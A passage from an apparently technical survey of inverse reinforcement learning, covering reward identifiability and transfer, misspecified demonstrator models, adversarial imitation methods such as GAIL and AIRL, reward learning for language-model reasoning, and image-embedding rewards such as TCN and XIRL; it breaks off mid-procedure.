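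For a learned reward to transfer to every environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require at least two demonstrators with the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Earlier work had shown that two environments can be enough if the learner knows both demonstrators' exact action probabilities. They show that this can fail when the learner has only a finite number of recordings. In their example, the demonstrators want to be in the second of two states. Actions have no effect in one training environment, and in the other a single action has a very slight effect. Both demonstrators therefore act almost at random, and the opposite of their reward explains the recordings almost perfectly. The two environments meet the condition from the earlier work, but a robot trained on the opposite reward does badly in environments where its actions matter.

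They therefore measure how different the environments are. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that behaviour there does not reveal, and these sets can be compared like two planes in space, by the angle θ between them. Their bound for two demonstrators is

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

Here ε is the most that a policy trained on the learned reward can lose in any environment, and ε̂ is how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal under that reward. The constants η and σ depend on the task and the noise. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

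The constants make the bound impractical. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an ordinary amount of noise, the bound on the loss is more than 10¹⁷ times ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that less demanding conditions might suffice. Their experiment supports the idea that the angle matters. They learned rewards from two demonstrators in a windy grid world, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and tested the rewards with a south wind and with shifted controls. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different, and the learned rewards transferred better.

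Villin and colleagues tested transfer in random decision processes with 20 states and five actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. In one kind of training set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were much more alike than others. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

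| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one training environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. This contradicts the usual argument for IRL, at least in these small worlds. Villin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation in which the loss in a new environment has two parts. One part shrinks as the learner sees more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals, so more demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce it.

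### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Real people don't follow any of the standard behavioural models exactly. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each model tolerates when the learner has unlimited data:

| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right ranking of policies | Errors that still give the right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | The wrong β | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
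| Maximum causal entropy | The wrong amount of noise | No simple description |

Assuming the wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. If the corridor's demonstrator has β = 5 and the learner assumes β = 1, the inferred rewards are five times too large, but this doesn't affect any decisions.

Other errors can distort the ranking. Suppose that at position 3 the demonstrator moves right 50% of the time, stays 20% of the time, and moves left 30% of the time out of a habit of stepping back. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that moving right is best, but wrongly infers that moving left is better than staying. This error does not matter if the robot learns to act optimally, but it could matter if someone uses the inferred reward to compare imperfect policies.

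Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the reward. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at position 3 moves right 33.6% of the time if the reward is (0, 0, 0, 0.01) and 31.4% of the time if it is (0, 0, 0, −0.01). A small bias or too few recordings could therefore make a learner confuse a demonstrator who wants to reach position 4 with one who wants to avoid it. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. However, their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they suggest excluding because few demonstrators are likely to have them.

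### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

The transfer theorems imply that none of the standard models tolerates any error, however small, in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Suppose demonstrators use γ = 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89 and uses the inferred reward with that value. Some pairs of demonstrators behave identically even though their rewards are opposites when γ is 0.89, so the learner infers the same reward for both. The two true rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them, which is a very large error on this scale. The same argument applies if the learner is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities, for example because it misjudges how slippery the floor is.

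The most extreme cases again need very large hidden rewards, but bigger errors in γ can lead the learner to wrong conclusions even with ordinary rewards. Suppose the demonstrator has the reward (0, 0.8, 0, 1) and γ = 0.9. Walking past position 2 is optimal because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.8. A learner that assumes γ = 0.75 concludes that if positions 3 and 4 have rewards of 0 and 1, position 2 can have a reward of at most 0.75. It therefore rules out the true reward, and more demonstrations cannot correct the mistake.

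Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. They recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and they warn against relying on IRL alone to find out what people want.

### Demonstrators with systematic biases

People also make mistakes that are not random. They may be short-sighted or too optimistic, for example. It is hard to study how such biases affect IRL in real people, because nobody can assign a person a particular bias or know their true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

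- **Choice of action:** the demonstrator makes random errors, as in the Boltzmann-rational model.
- **Transition probabilities:** the demonstrator overestimates or underestimates how much control they have, or expects good or bad outcomes too often.
- **Rewards:** the demonstrator weighs losses more heavily than gains and pays too little attention to their size.
- **Adding up rewards:** the demonstrator cares about the best moment and not the total.
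- **Discounting:** the demonstrator looks only a few steps ahead or discounts the near future too steeply.

They tested these biases in 20 random decision processes with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner used exact Bayesian inference, so any errors came from the behaviour or the assumed model rather than from approximate inference.

When the learner knew the bias, most of the biased demonstrators were more informative than a perfectly rational one. With recordings of 30 steps, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that improved inference. An optimistic demonstrator was the most informative. The results in a grid world were similar, and short-sighted demonstrators also helped in a driving simulation.

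In the corridor, a biased demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a rational one. A rational demonstrator always moves right under both (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A short-sighted demonstrator, who compares only the rewards of the positions one step away, also always moves right under the second reward. Under the first, positions 1, 2 and 3 look equally good, so the short-sighted demonstrator wanders between positions 1 and 2 until it happens to reach position 3, then heads for the goal. A learner that knows the demonstrator is short-sighted can therefore tell the two rewards apart.

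But if the learner assumes that the wandering demonstrator is rational, it concludes all the moves at positions 1 and 2 are equally good. The reward (0.9, 0.9, 0, 1) would explain this, and makes positions 1 and 2 almost as attractive as the goal. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength still gave better results than assuming random noise. But real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has described.

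### Preferences that change with time

Experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, someone deciding whether to join values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

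Someone who does not foresee this change of mind buys the membership and never exercises. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting and perfect rationality must infer that this person likes buying memberships, or at least does not mind the cost.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. Under any other kind, it is unclear which policy is best, because the person's answer depends on when they are asked. Skalse and Abate define three models of such a person's behavior. They show that, in general, IRL cannot learn enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy, even with unlimited data and the right model. By contrast, under the standard noisy models, IRL can determine the ranking of all policies in the original environment.

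### Learning the biases from data

Since the wrong model can be so harmful, it would be useful to learn the model and the reward together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot make this possible. They describe a demonstrator by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Very different combinations can produce the same behaviour, as in the corridor:

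| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the policy with the highest return | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Chooses the policy with the lowest return | (0, 0, 0, −1) |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for anything else |
| Always moves right, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

A robot that maximised the second reward would avoid the goal, and one that maximised the fourth could do anything. Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help, because each kind of combination can be adapted to fit any behaviour, including everything the demonstrator would do in every possible situation.

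Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest combination, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe, does not work either. Running a program for the planner and the reward produces the behaviour, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The combinations in the last two rows are almost that simple, because they consist of a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. The true combination is probably more complex, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes and which reflect what the person wants. In the corridor, "always move right" is shorter than a planning algorithm with a reward.

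Simplicity counts slightly against the second row, since reversing the planner and the reward takes extra instructions. If these took ten bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would make the reversed combination about 1,000 times less probable. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and the reversed version could be shorter in another language. Simplicity also doesn't rule out the planner that always moves right.

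Skalse and Abate describe these results as impossibility theorems for learning the planner and the reward at the same time from one stream of data. The standard methods avoid this impossibility by fixing the planner in advance, but they may choose the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. For example, the learner might assume that people are roughly rational in simple situations, or that actions they say they regret were mistakes.

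Other information about the reward can help in the same way. Suppose someone pays the demonstrator in the corridor to stop at position 1, and it does. If the learner assumes that the payment is a reward, it can reject both the planner that seeks the lowest return and the one that always moves right. It could then use what it has learned about the planner in tasks where the reward is unknown.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated biased demonstrators plan. One version learned from tasks with known rewards, and another started by assuming that the demonstrators were close to optimal. Learning the bias could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong one. However, the network only approximated planning, and the accuracy lost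 by not using an exact planner outweighed this benefit.

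## Neural-network rewards trained against the learner's own behaviour

Most of the methods so far work out how someone would behave under each reward they consider. This is easy in a corridor but impossible for a robot arm. From 2016, researchers avoided this step by comparing the demonstrations with samples of the learner's own behaviour during training. This made neural networks practical as reward functions, although some of the resulting methods imitate well without producing a reusable reward.

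### The cost of solving for every reward

According to Rawat and Rust, solving a decision process exactly takes repeated rounds of value updates, and the number of operations in each round is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the corridor, that is 3 × 4² = 48. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each variable into only ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states, so a single round would take more than 10²⁸ operations. The learner needs many rounds for each reward and has to try many rewards. It also needs the transition probabilities, which nobody knows for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

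In maximum entropy IRL, the costly quantity is Z, the sum of exp(R(ζ)) over all possible paths ζ, where R(ζ) is a path's total reward. A learner can estimate Z from M sampled paths if it knows the probability q(ζ) of sampling each one:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for some paths being sampled more often than others. In the earlier example with three routes and no rewards, the true Z is 3. A driver who chooses at random at each junction takes route 3 half the time and routes 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. Route 3 therefore counts as 1/0.5 = 2, routes 1 and 2 each count as 1/0.25 = 4, and the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.

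The estimate is poor if the samples miss high-reward paths. The ideal sampler would choose each path with probability proportional to exp(R(ζ)), the same distribution the model assigns to the demonstrator's paths. But finding such a sampler means solving the reinforcement learning problem that the learner was meant to avoid.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, solved this by improving the reward and the sampler together. They write in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their method repeats three steps:

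1. Run the current policy a few times and add the resulting paths to the stored samples.
2. Adjust the reward network to raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower that of the sampled paths. Each sample has a weight proportional to exp(R(ζ))/q(ζ).
3. Improve the policy slightly for the new reward.

The policy never has to be optimal for any intermediate reward. The policy also exposes mistakes in the reward. If the reward network gives a high reward to behaviour the demonstrator never showed, the policy moves towards that behaviour, and the next update lowers the reward for it.

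A neural network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the reward along a path, and the other encourages the reward to rise steadily during a demonstration.

They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Its two tasks were placing a dish in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup that it had to locate by camera. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. With a cost function that the researchers wrote by hand for the first task, the robot was so rough that it cracked a plate. The table shows the success rates. The earlier method in the first column also used sampling but did not adapt its sampler.

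| Task | Earlier method | Policy trained together with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

For pouring, the policy was much more useful than the reward. Finn and colleagues suggest that the reward explained the demonstrations only in the region where the robot had collected samples. They note that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. They also tried to learn rewards directly from image pixels, but too many different rewards fitted the demonstrations.

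### Imitation with a discriminator

A learner that only has to produce a policy may not need to infer a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) argued this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* using the occupancy measure, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. They proved that if the reward can be any function of state and action, maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A learner can therefore try to match that occupancy measure directly.

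Exactly matching a few recordings would force the learner to avoid every state and action that happened not to appear in them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a looser comparison. It trains a classifier network, called a discriminator, to estimate D(s, a), the probability that a state-action pair comes from the demonstrations rather than the learner. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is high for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator, as it does between the two networks in generative adversarial networks, which had recently succeeded at producing realistic images.

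For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

where ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and ρ_π is the learner's. Suppose a learner in the corridor stays at position 1 half the time but otherwise moves right. The demonstrator's count for moving right from position 1 is 1, and its count for staying is 0. The learner's count is 0.91 for each. D is therefore 1/1.91 = 0.52 for moving right and 0 for staying, which gives rewards of 0.74 and 0. The learner should move right more often.

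Once it always does so, the counts match, D is 1/2 for every move either of them makes, and the reward is always log 2, or about 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. A constant reward of 0.69 gives every policy in the corridor a return of 6.9, so a new robot would learn nothing from it. Saving the discriminator from an earlier stage would not help, because its output depends on the learner's mistakes at the time.

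GAIL was a large advance in imitation at the time. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, it almost always achieved at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random actions score 0. On a humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL required a lot of practice, about as much as the demonstrator had needed to learn from the true reward. These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still use the same alternating training.

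### A discriminator that contains a reward

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that a reward remains when training ends. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), starts with the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The network learns only f. The other quantity, π(a | s), is the probability that the current policy takes the action, which the learner can look up. The policy's reward is

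log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The last term favours actions that the policy rarely takes. Summing the expression over time gives the objective of maximum causal entropy reinforcement learning, with f as the reward.

When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is again 1/2 everywhere. But this now requires exp(f) to equal π, so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Under maximum causal entropy, that logarithm is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good each action is compared with the others in the same state.

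The advantage explains the demonstrations, but it also depends on how the original environment works. A similar reward sent the corridor robot the wrong way when someone reversed its controls. Fu and colleagues therefore divided f into two parts, each with its own network:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that depends on where an action leads. Suppose the demonstrator's reward r depends only on the state and each action has a single possible outcome. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), and at the optimum f must equal it. Rearranging gives

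γ[h(s') − V(s')] = r(s) − g(s) + h(s) − V(s)

The right-hand side does not depend on s', so h − V must be the same for all the states that the robot can reach in one step from s. If these sets of reachable states overlap enough to connect all the states, as they do in the corridor, h − V is a single constant c. Then h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c, so g recovers the reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

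In the corridor, take a noisy demonstrator with the reward (0, 0, 0, 1), which has soft values of 16.20, 17.44, 19.09 and 20.99 in the four positions. At position 3 the result is as follows:

| Action | Demonstrator's probability | f |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.4% | −3.39 |
| Stay | 14.8% | −1.91 |
| Right | 81.8% | −0.20 |

All of f here comes from h. For example, f for moving right is 0.9 × 20.99 − 19.09 = −0.20. The reward g is 0 at position 3 and 1 at position 4, so it remains correct if someone reverses the controls.

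### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested whether their learned rewards still worked after the environment changed. In small random decision processes with 16 states, a reward term g that depended only on the state recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. A reward that also depended on actions led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

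In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. After it learned to pass a wall on the left, the researchers moved the wall so that the point had to pass on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The version whose reward depended on actions kept rewarding the old, now blocked route. The policy learned by GAIL averaged −29.9, and an earlier adversarial method that evaluated whole trajectories scored about −40.

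The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers disabled and shrank two of its legs, so it had to move differently. Training on the state-only AIRL reward taught it to turn forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

| Method | Average score with the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Policy learned by GAIL | −58.8 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
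| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The learned reward was useful, but the ant scored less than half as much with it as with the true reward. Making the reward depend only on the state can also harm ordinary imitation. On a running task where nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. The demonstrator scored 1,811.

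### Doubts about the transfer guarantee

Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward transfers to every environment if the true reward is also state-only and the links connect all the states. Without such a restriction on the reward, the transfer theorems of Skalse and Abate rule out any general guarantee. But *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the condition on the links is not always enough, using an example with three states. Two are absorbing, and the third leads to each of the three with equal probability, so it links them all and the condition holds. But if these probabilities are the same for every action, the demonstrator's choices reveal nothing about the reward.

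Zhang and colleagues propose replacing this with the condition that the demonstrator's transition matrix minus the identity matrix has rank one less than the number of states. They acknowledge that nobody can check this when the transition probabilities are unknown, but argue that it will usually hold in practice. The new condition is also insufficient. If the robot moves round a ring of three states whatever action it takes, the condition holds, but the robot's behaviour again gives no information about its reward. In environments where each action has one outcome, the original condition is still more reliable.

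The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also affects transfer. Several research groups had reported poor transfer with AIRL after replacing its original algorithm with soft actor-critic, which learns faster and adds a bonus for acting randomly. Zhang and colleagues prove that with this bonus, the recovered state-only reward can contain an extra term that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the original environment. Their proof assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward alone, so the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm without the bonus and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy. In three maze tests and two ant tests, this combination came close to training on the true reward, while rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly.

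The ant test may have favoured AIRL. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that its own version of AIRL could not teach a modified ant to walk again, and suggested that the changes to leg size in the original test might have made relearning easier. However, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported an average score of 348 with a crippled ant, using a reward that depended on actions. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' theory, which says that a reward must be state-only to work after every possible change, since a reward that depends on actions may still work after some changes.

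### Demonstrations without actions

A GAIL discriminator requires the demonstrator's actions. AIRL also requires them, even with a state-only reward, because its discriminator uses the policy's probability of each demonstrated action. A video shows what happened but doesn't provide these actions as data.

Torabi and colleagues adapted GAIL to this situation. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes their method, generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), in which the discriminator receives a state and the next state, (s, s'), instead of a state and an action. The learner has to discover by trial and error which of its actions produce transitions like the demonstrator's.

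A corridor robot with reversed controls can therefore learn from a recording of one with normal controls. Like GAIL, the method still leaves no reusable reward, because the discriminator's output is 1/2 once the learner's transitions match the demonstrator's. It also assumes that the learner and the demonstrator can make the same transitions, which is often untrue when a robot arm learns from a video of a human hand.

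### Learning the Q-function directly

Adversarial training can be unstable because each network's target moves as the other one learns. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by training only a Q-function. It uses the soft Bellman equation in reverse. Any function Q(s, a) implies a set of soft values V, a policy, and exactly one reward that would make this policy optimal:

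R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')]

A single network therefore supplies both the reward and the policy, and there is no separate reinforcement learning problem to solve. The learner chooses Q to maximise

E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] − E[V(s₀)] − penalty on large rewards

where the first average is over the demonstrations. That term is the demonstrator's return under the implied reward. The second is the most that any policy could earn under it, including the bonus for randomness. Maximising the difference makes the demonstrator look as close to optimal as possible.

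Without the penalty, the method would reduce to behavioural cloning. Substituting the formula for R would make the values cancel along each recording, leaving the discounted sum of the demonstrated actions' log probabilities, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ). With the penalty, the learner must explain the choices with small rewards, so it has to take account of where actions lead. The learned reward is still only one of many that fit, and it depends on actions, so it has no general guarantee of transfer.

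Rawat and Rust also see promise in methods that learn from sampled transitions without adversarial training. They suggest combining these methods with the economists' practice of first estimating choice probabilities from the data.

### Language models that learn from expert answers

The same ideas now apply to language models. The state is a question and the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrations are answers by experts. The usual way to use these answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning because the model learns to predict each token of the expert's text. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length before answering. However, it normally requires a verifier, such as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem, and many kinds of writing have no such check.

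Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use IRL to learn reasoning from expert answers alone. The expert's own reasoning is missing from the data, and a model could reach any answer through a vast number of different lines of thought, so calculating the probability of the expert's answer is impractical. Their method, RARO, learns a reward r for answers instead. If training maximises this reward while holding the model close to its starting version π₀, the probability of answer a to question q becomes

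π(a | q) ∝ π₀(a | q) exp(r(a, q)/λ)

where λ sets how strongly training holds the model back. This is the maximum entropy formula with the starting model as a baseline, and the update has the familiar form too: raise the reward of the expert's answers and lower that of the model's own.

The reward comes from a critic, which is the same language model with a different prompt. At first, the critic judged one answer at a time. As the model's answers improved, the critic's judgments became close to guesses, and the noisy rewards made training unstable. In the final version, the critic compares an expert's answer with the model's, reasons about them, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer, and the model gets 1 when the critic mistakes the model's answer for the expert's. Both get a partial reward for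 a tie.

In one of the maths experiments, the critic received a partial reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie. Guessing between two equally good answers earns 0.5 on average, so the critic does better by declaring a tie unless its guess has more than a 55% chance of being right. When the critic declares a tie, the model receives a steady reward instead of a random one.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving general maths problems (DeepMath) and writing poems. They started with Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained to reason. The model for Countdown had 1.5 billion parameters, and those for the other results shown here had 7 billion. GPT-5 judged the poems against poems by experts.

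RARO was compared with four other ways of using the same expert answers. The first was ordinary fine-tuning. The second had the model write an explanation for each expert answer and then trained it on both. The third trained the model, over several rounds, to prefer expert answers to its own. The fourth rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable.

| Method | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poems preferred to the expert's |
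|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning with added explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Preference training | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

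RARO beat every other method that lacked a verifier. It came close to the method with a verifier on Countdown but was almost nine points behind on DeepMath. On Countdown, it also learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack, which the fine-tuned model did not do. Allowing up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised RARO's accuracy to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit.

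The design of the critic accounts for much of this. On DeepMath with the smallest model, RARO scored 41.3%, compared with 37.7% for the best alternative without a verifier. The advantage disappeared when the critic judged single answers (36.9%), did not reason (35.9%) or trained without a store of past answers (35.4%). After training, using the critic to choose among 16 answers from the smallest model in a knockout tournament raised accuracy to 53.6%. Cai and colleagues leave larger models and more interpretable rewards to future work.

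Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed more directly at a reusable reward. Their demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, and their critic scores individual tokens. A critic trained only to separate expert text from the model's text might learn to recognise the expert's style. They therefore counted the model's own solutions as good examples if they reached the expert's final answer, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The method needs no separate verifier, but it requires final answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for tasks such as writing poetry.

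Despite its name, R-AIRL keeps only AIRL's formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier without the policy term or the separate shaping function h, so the proof that AIRL recovers the true reward does not apply.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school maths, medical questions and a broad science benchmark. They tried rewards on every token, on every fifteenth token, and only at the end. With the best option for each model and subject, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. Choosing the best of three versions somewhat favours R-AIRL, but its gains in maths were large. One model scored 85.8% with a reward only at the end, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

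The rewards were also useful for choosing among finished solutions. When a model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, picking the one with the highest reward beat picking at random in 26 of 27 tests. Rewards learned on other subjects or with other models also improved the selection of a fine-tuned model's solutions in all 18 combinations tested, by up to 13 percentage points.

To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues planted a single error in correct maths solutions. The largest drop in token scores was within one token of the error in 48 to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The critic had seen planted errors during training, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

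More detailed rewards were less reliable for training. With a reward on every token, the model that had reached 85.8% in school maths scored 38.4%, far below ordinary fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while answer accuracy did not.

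## Rewards from visual similarity to a goal or a demonstration

A robot that learns from video often has only camera images of the task, with no recorded actions and no list of features such as speed or lane. Finn and colleagues found that too many different rewards fit such recordings, so another approach fixes the form of the reward in advance. It rewards the robot for making the current image more similar to an image of the finished task, a demonstration or a written description. The result depends on how the method measures similarity.

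### Distance to a goal image

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose a camera above the corridor produces an image of four pixels, one per position. The robot's pixel has a brightness of 1 and the others are 0, so the goal image is (0, 0, 0, 1). The images from positions 1, 2 and 3 are all the same distance from it, √2 or about 1.41, so the reward is the same at all three even though position 3 is closest to the goal. If someone then turns on a lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.8, the image of a robot at position 4 becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.8). This is 1.6 away from the goal image, so the robot now gets a lower reward at the goal than it got anywhere else before the lamp was on. Moving the camera can change the pixels even more.

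Image-based rewards therefore pass each image through a neural network φ, which turns it into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers. The basic reward is

r(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where o is the current camera image and g is an image of the goal. An input image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers, while the embeddings in this section's main examples have between 32 and 1,024. The output is a single number, which is 0 when the two embeddings match and negative otherwise.

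If φ placed the corridor's positions at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any lighting, the rewards would be (−1, −2/3, −1/3, 0). This is the feasible reward (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) with the constant 1 subtracted. It is difficult to train a network whose distances follow the task this closely.

### Ignoring the camera angle

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used time to decide which images should have similar embeddings. Two people filmed each activity at once with smartphones, one of which moved around freely. Each training example consists of three frames. The "anchor" comes from one camera, the "positive" shows the same moment from the other camera, and the "negative" shows a different moment in the same recording. Training pushes the network to satisfy

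‖φ(anchor) − φ(positive)‖² + m < ‖φ(anchor) − φ(negative)‖²

where the margin m was 0.2. The anchor and the positive may look very different, so the network learns to ignore viewpoint, lighting and background. The anchor and the negative may look almost the same, so it has to pick up what changed between them, such as the tilt of a cup or the amount of liquid in it.

The reward compares the robot's image at each step t with frame t of a single demonstration video. If v_t and w_t are the embeddings of the demonstration and the robot's image, the reward is

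R = −a‖w_t − v_t‖² − b√(c + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

The first term gives a strong signal when the embeddings are far apart. The second matters more when they are close, and encourages precise movements at the end of training. The researchers chose the weights a and b by experiment, and c is a small constant.

Sermanet and colleagues trained an embedding on about an hour of video of people pouring, people handling cups in other ways, and robot arms handling cups. They then gave a real robot arm one video of a person pouring. After 10 rounds of 10 attempts, the arm consistently poured beads into a cup. With a different video, it needed 20 rounds. The arm failed with embeddings trained without paired camera views and with features from a network trained to classify photographs.

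Another test shows why the classifier's features were not enough. The task was to match each frame of one pouring video to the frame at the same stage in another. The average error was 18.8% of the reference length for the two-camera embedding, 25.8% for a single-camera version and 29.8% for the classifier's features, which was slightly worse than picking frames at random (28.1%).

Recordings from several cameras are rare online, and Sermanet and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. Matching by time step also penalises a robot for working at a different speed. If the corridor robot moves at half the demonstrator's speed, it is at position 2 when the demonstrator reaches position 4, so it loses reward even though it is making the right moves.

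### Ignoring the body

Differences in speed are common when the demonstrator and the robot have different bodies. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person may scoop them all up at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. Their method learns which frames correspond from videos of different bodies doing the same task, without labels. It uses a training procedure called temporal cycle-consistency:

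1. Pick frame t in one video and compute its embedding.
2. Find its match in a second video by averaging the embeddings of all the frames there, with weights proportional to exp(−squared distance).
3. Go back to the first video and give each frame k a probability β_k, proportional to exp(−squared distance) from that average.
4. Calculate the expected frame number, μ = Σ kβ_k, and use (μ − t)² as the loss.

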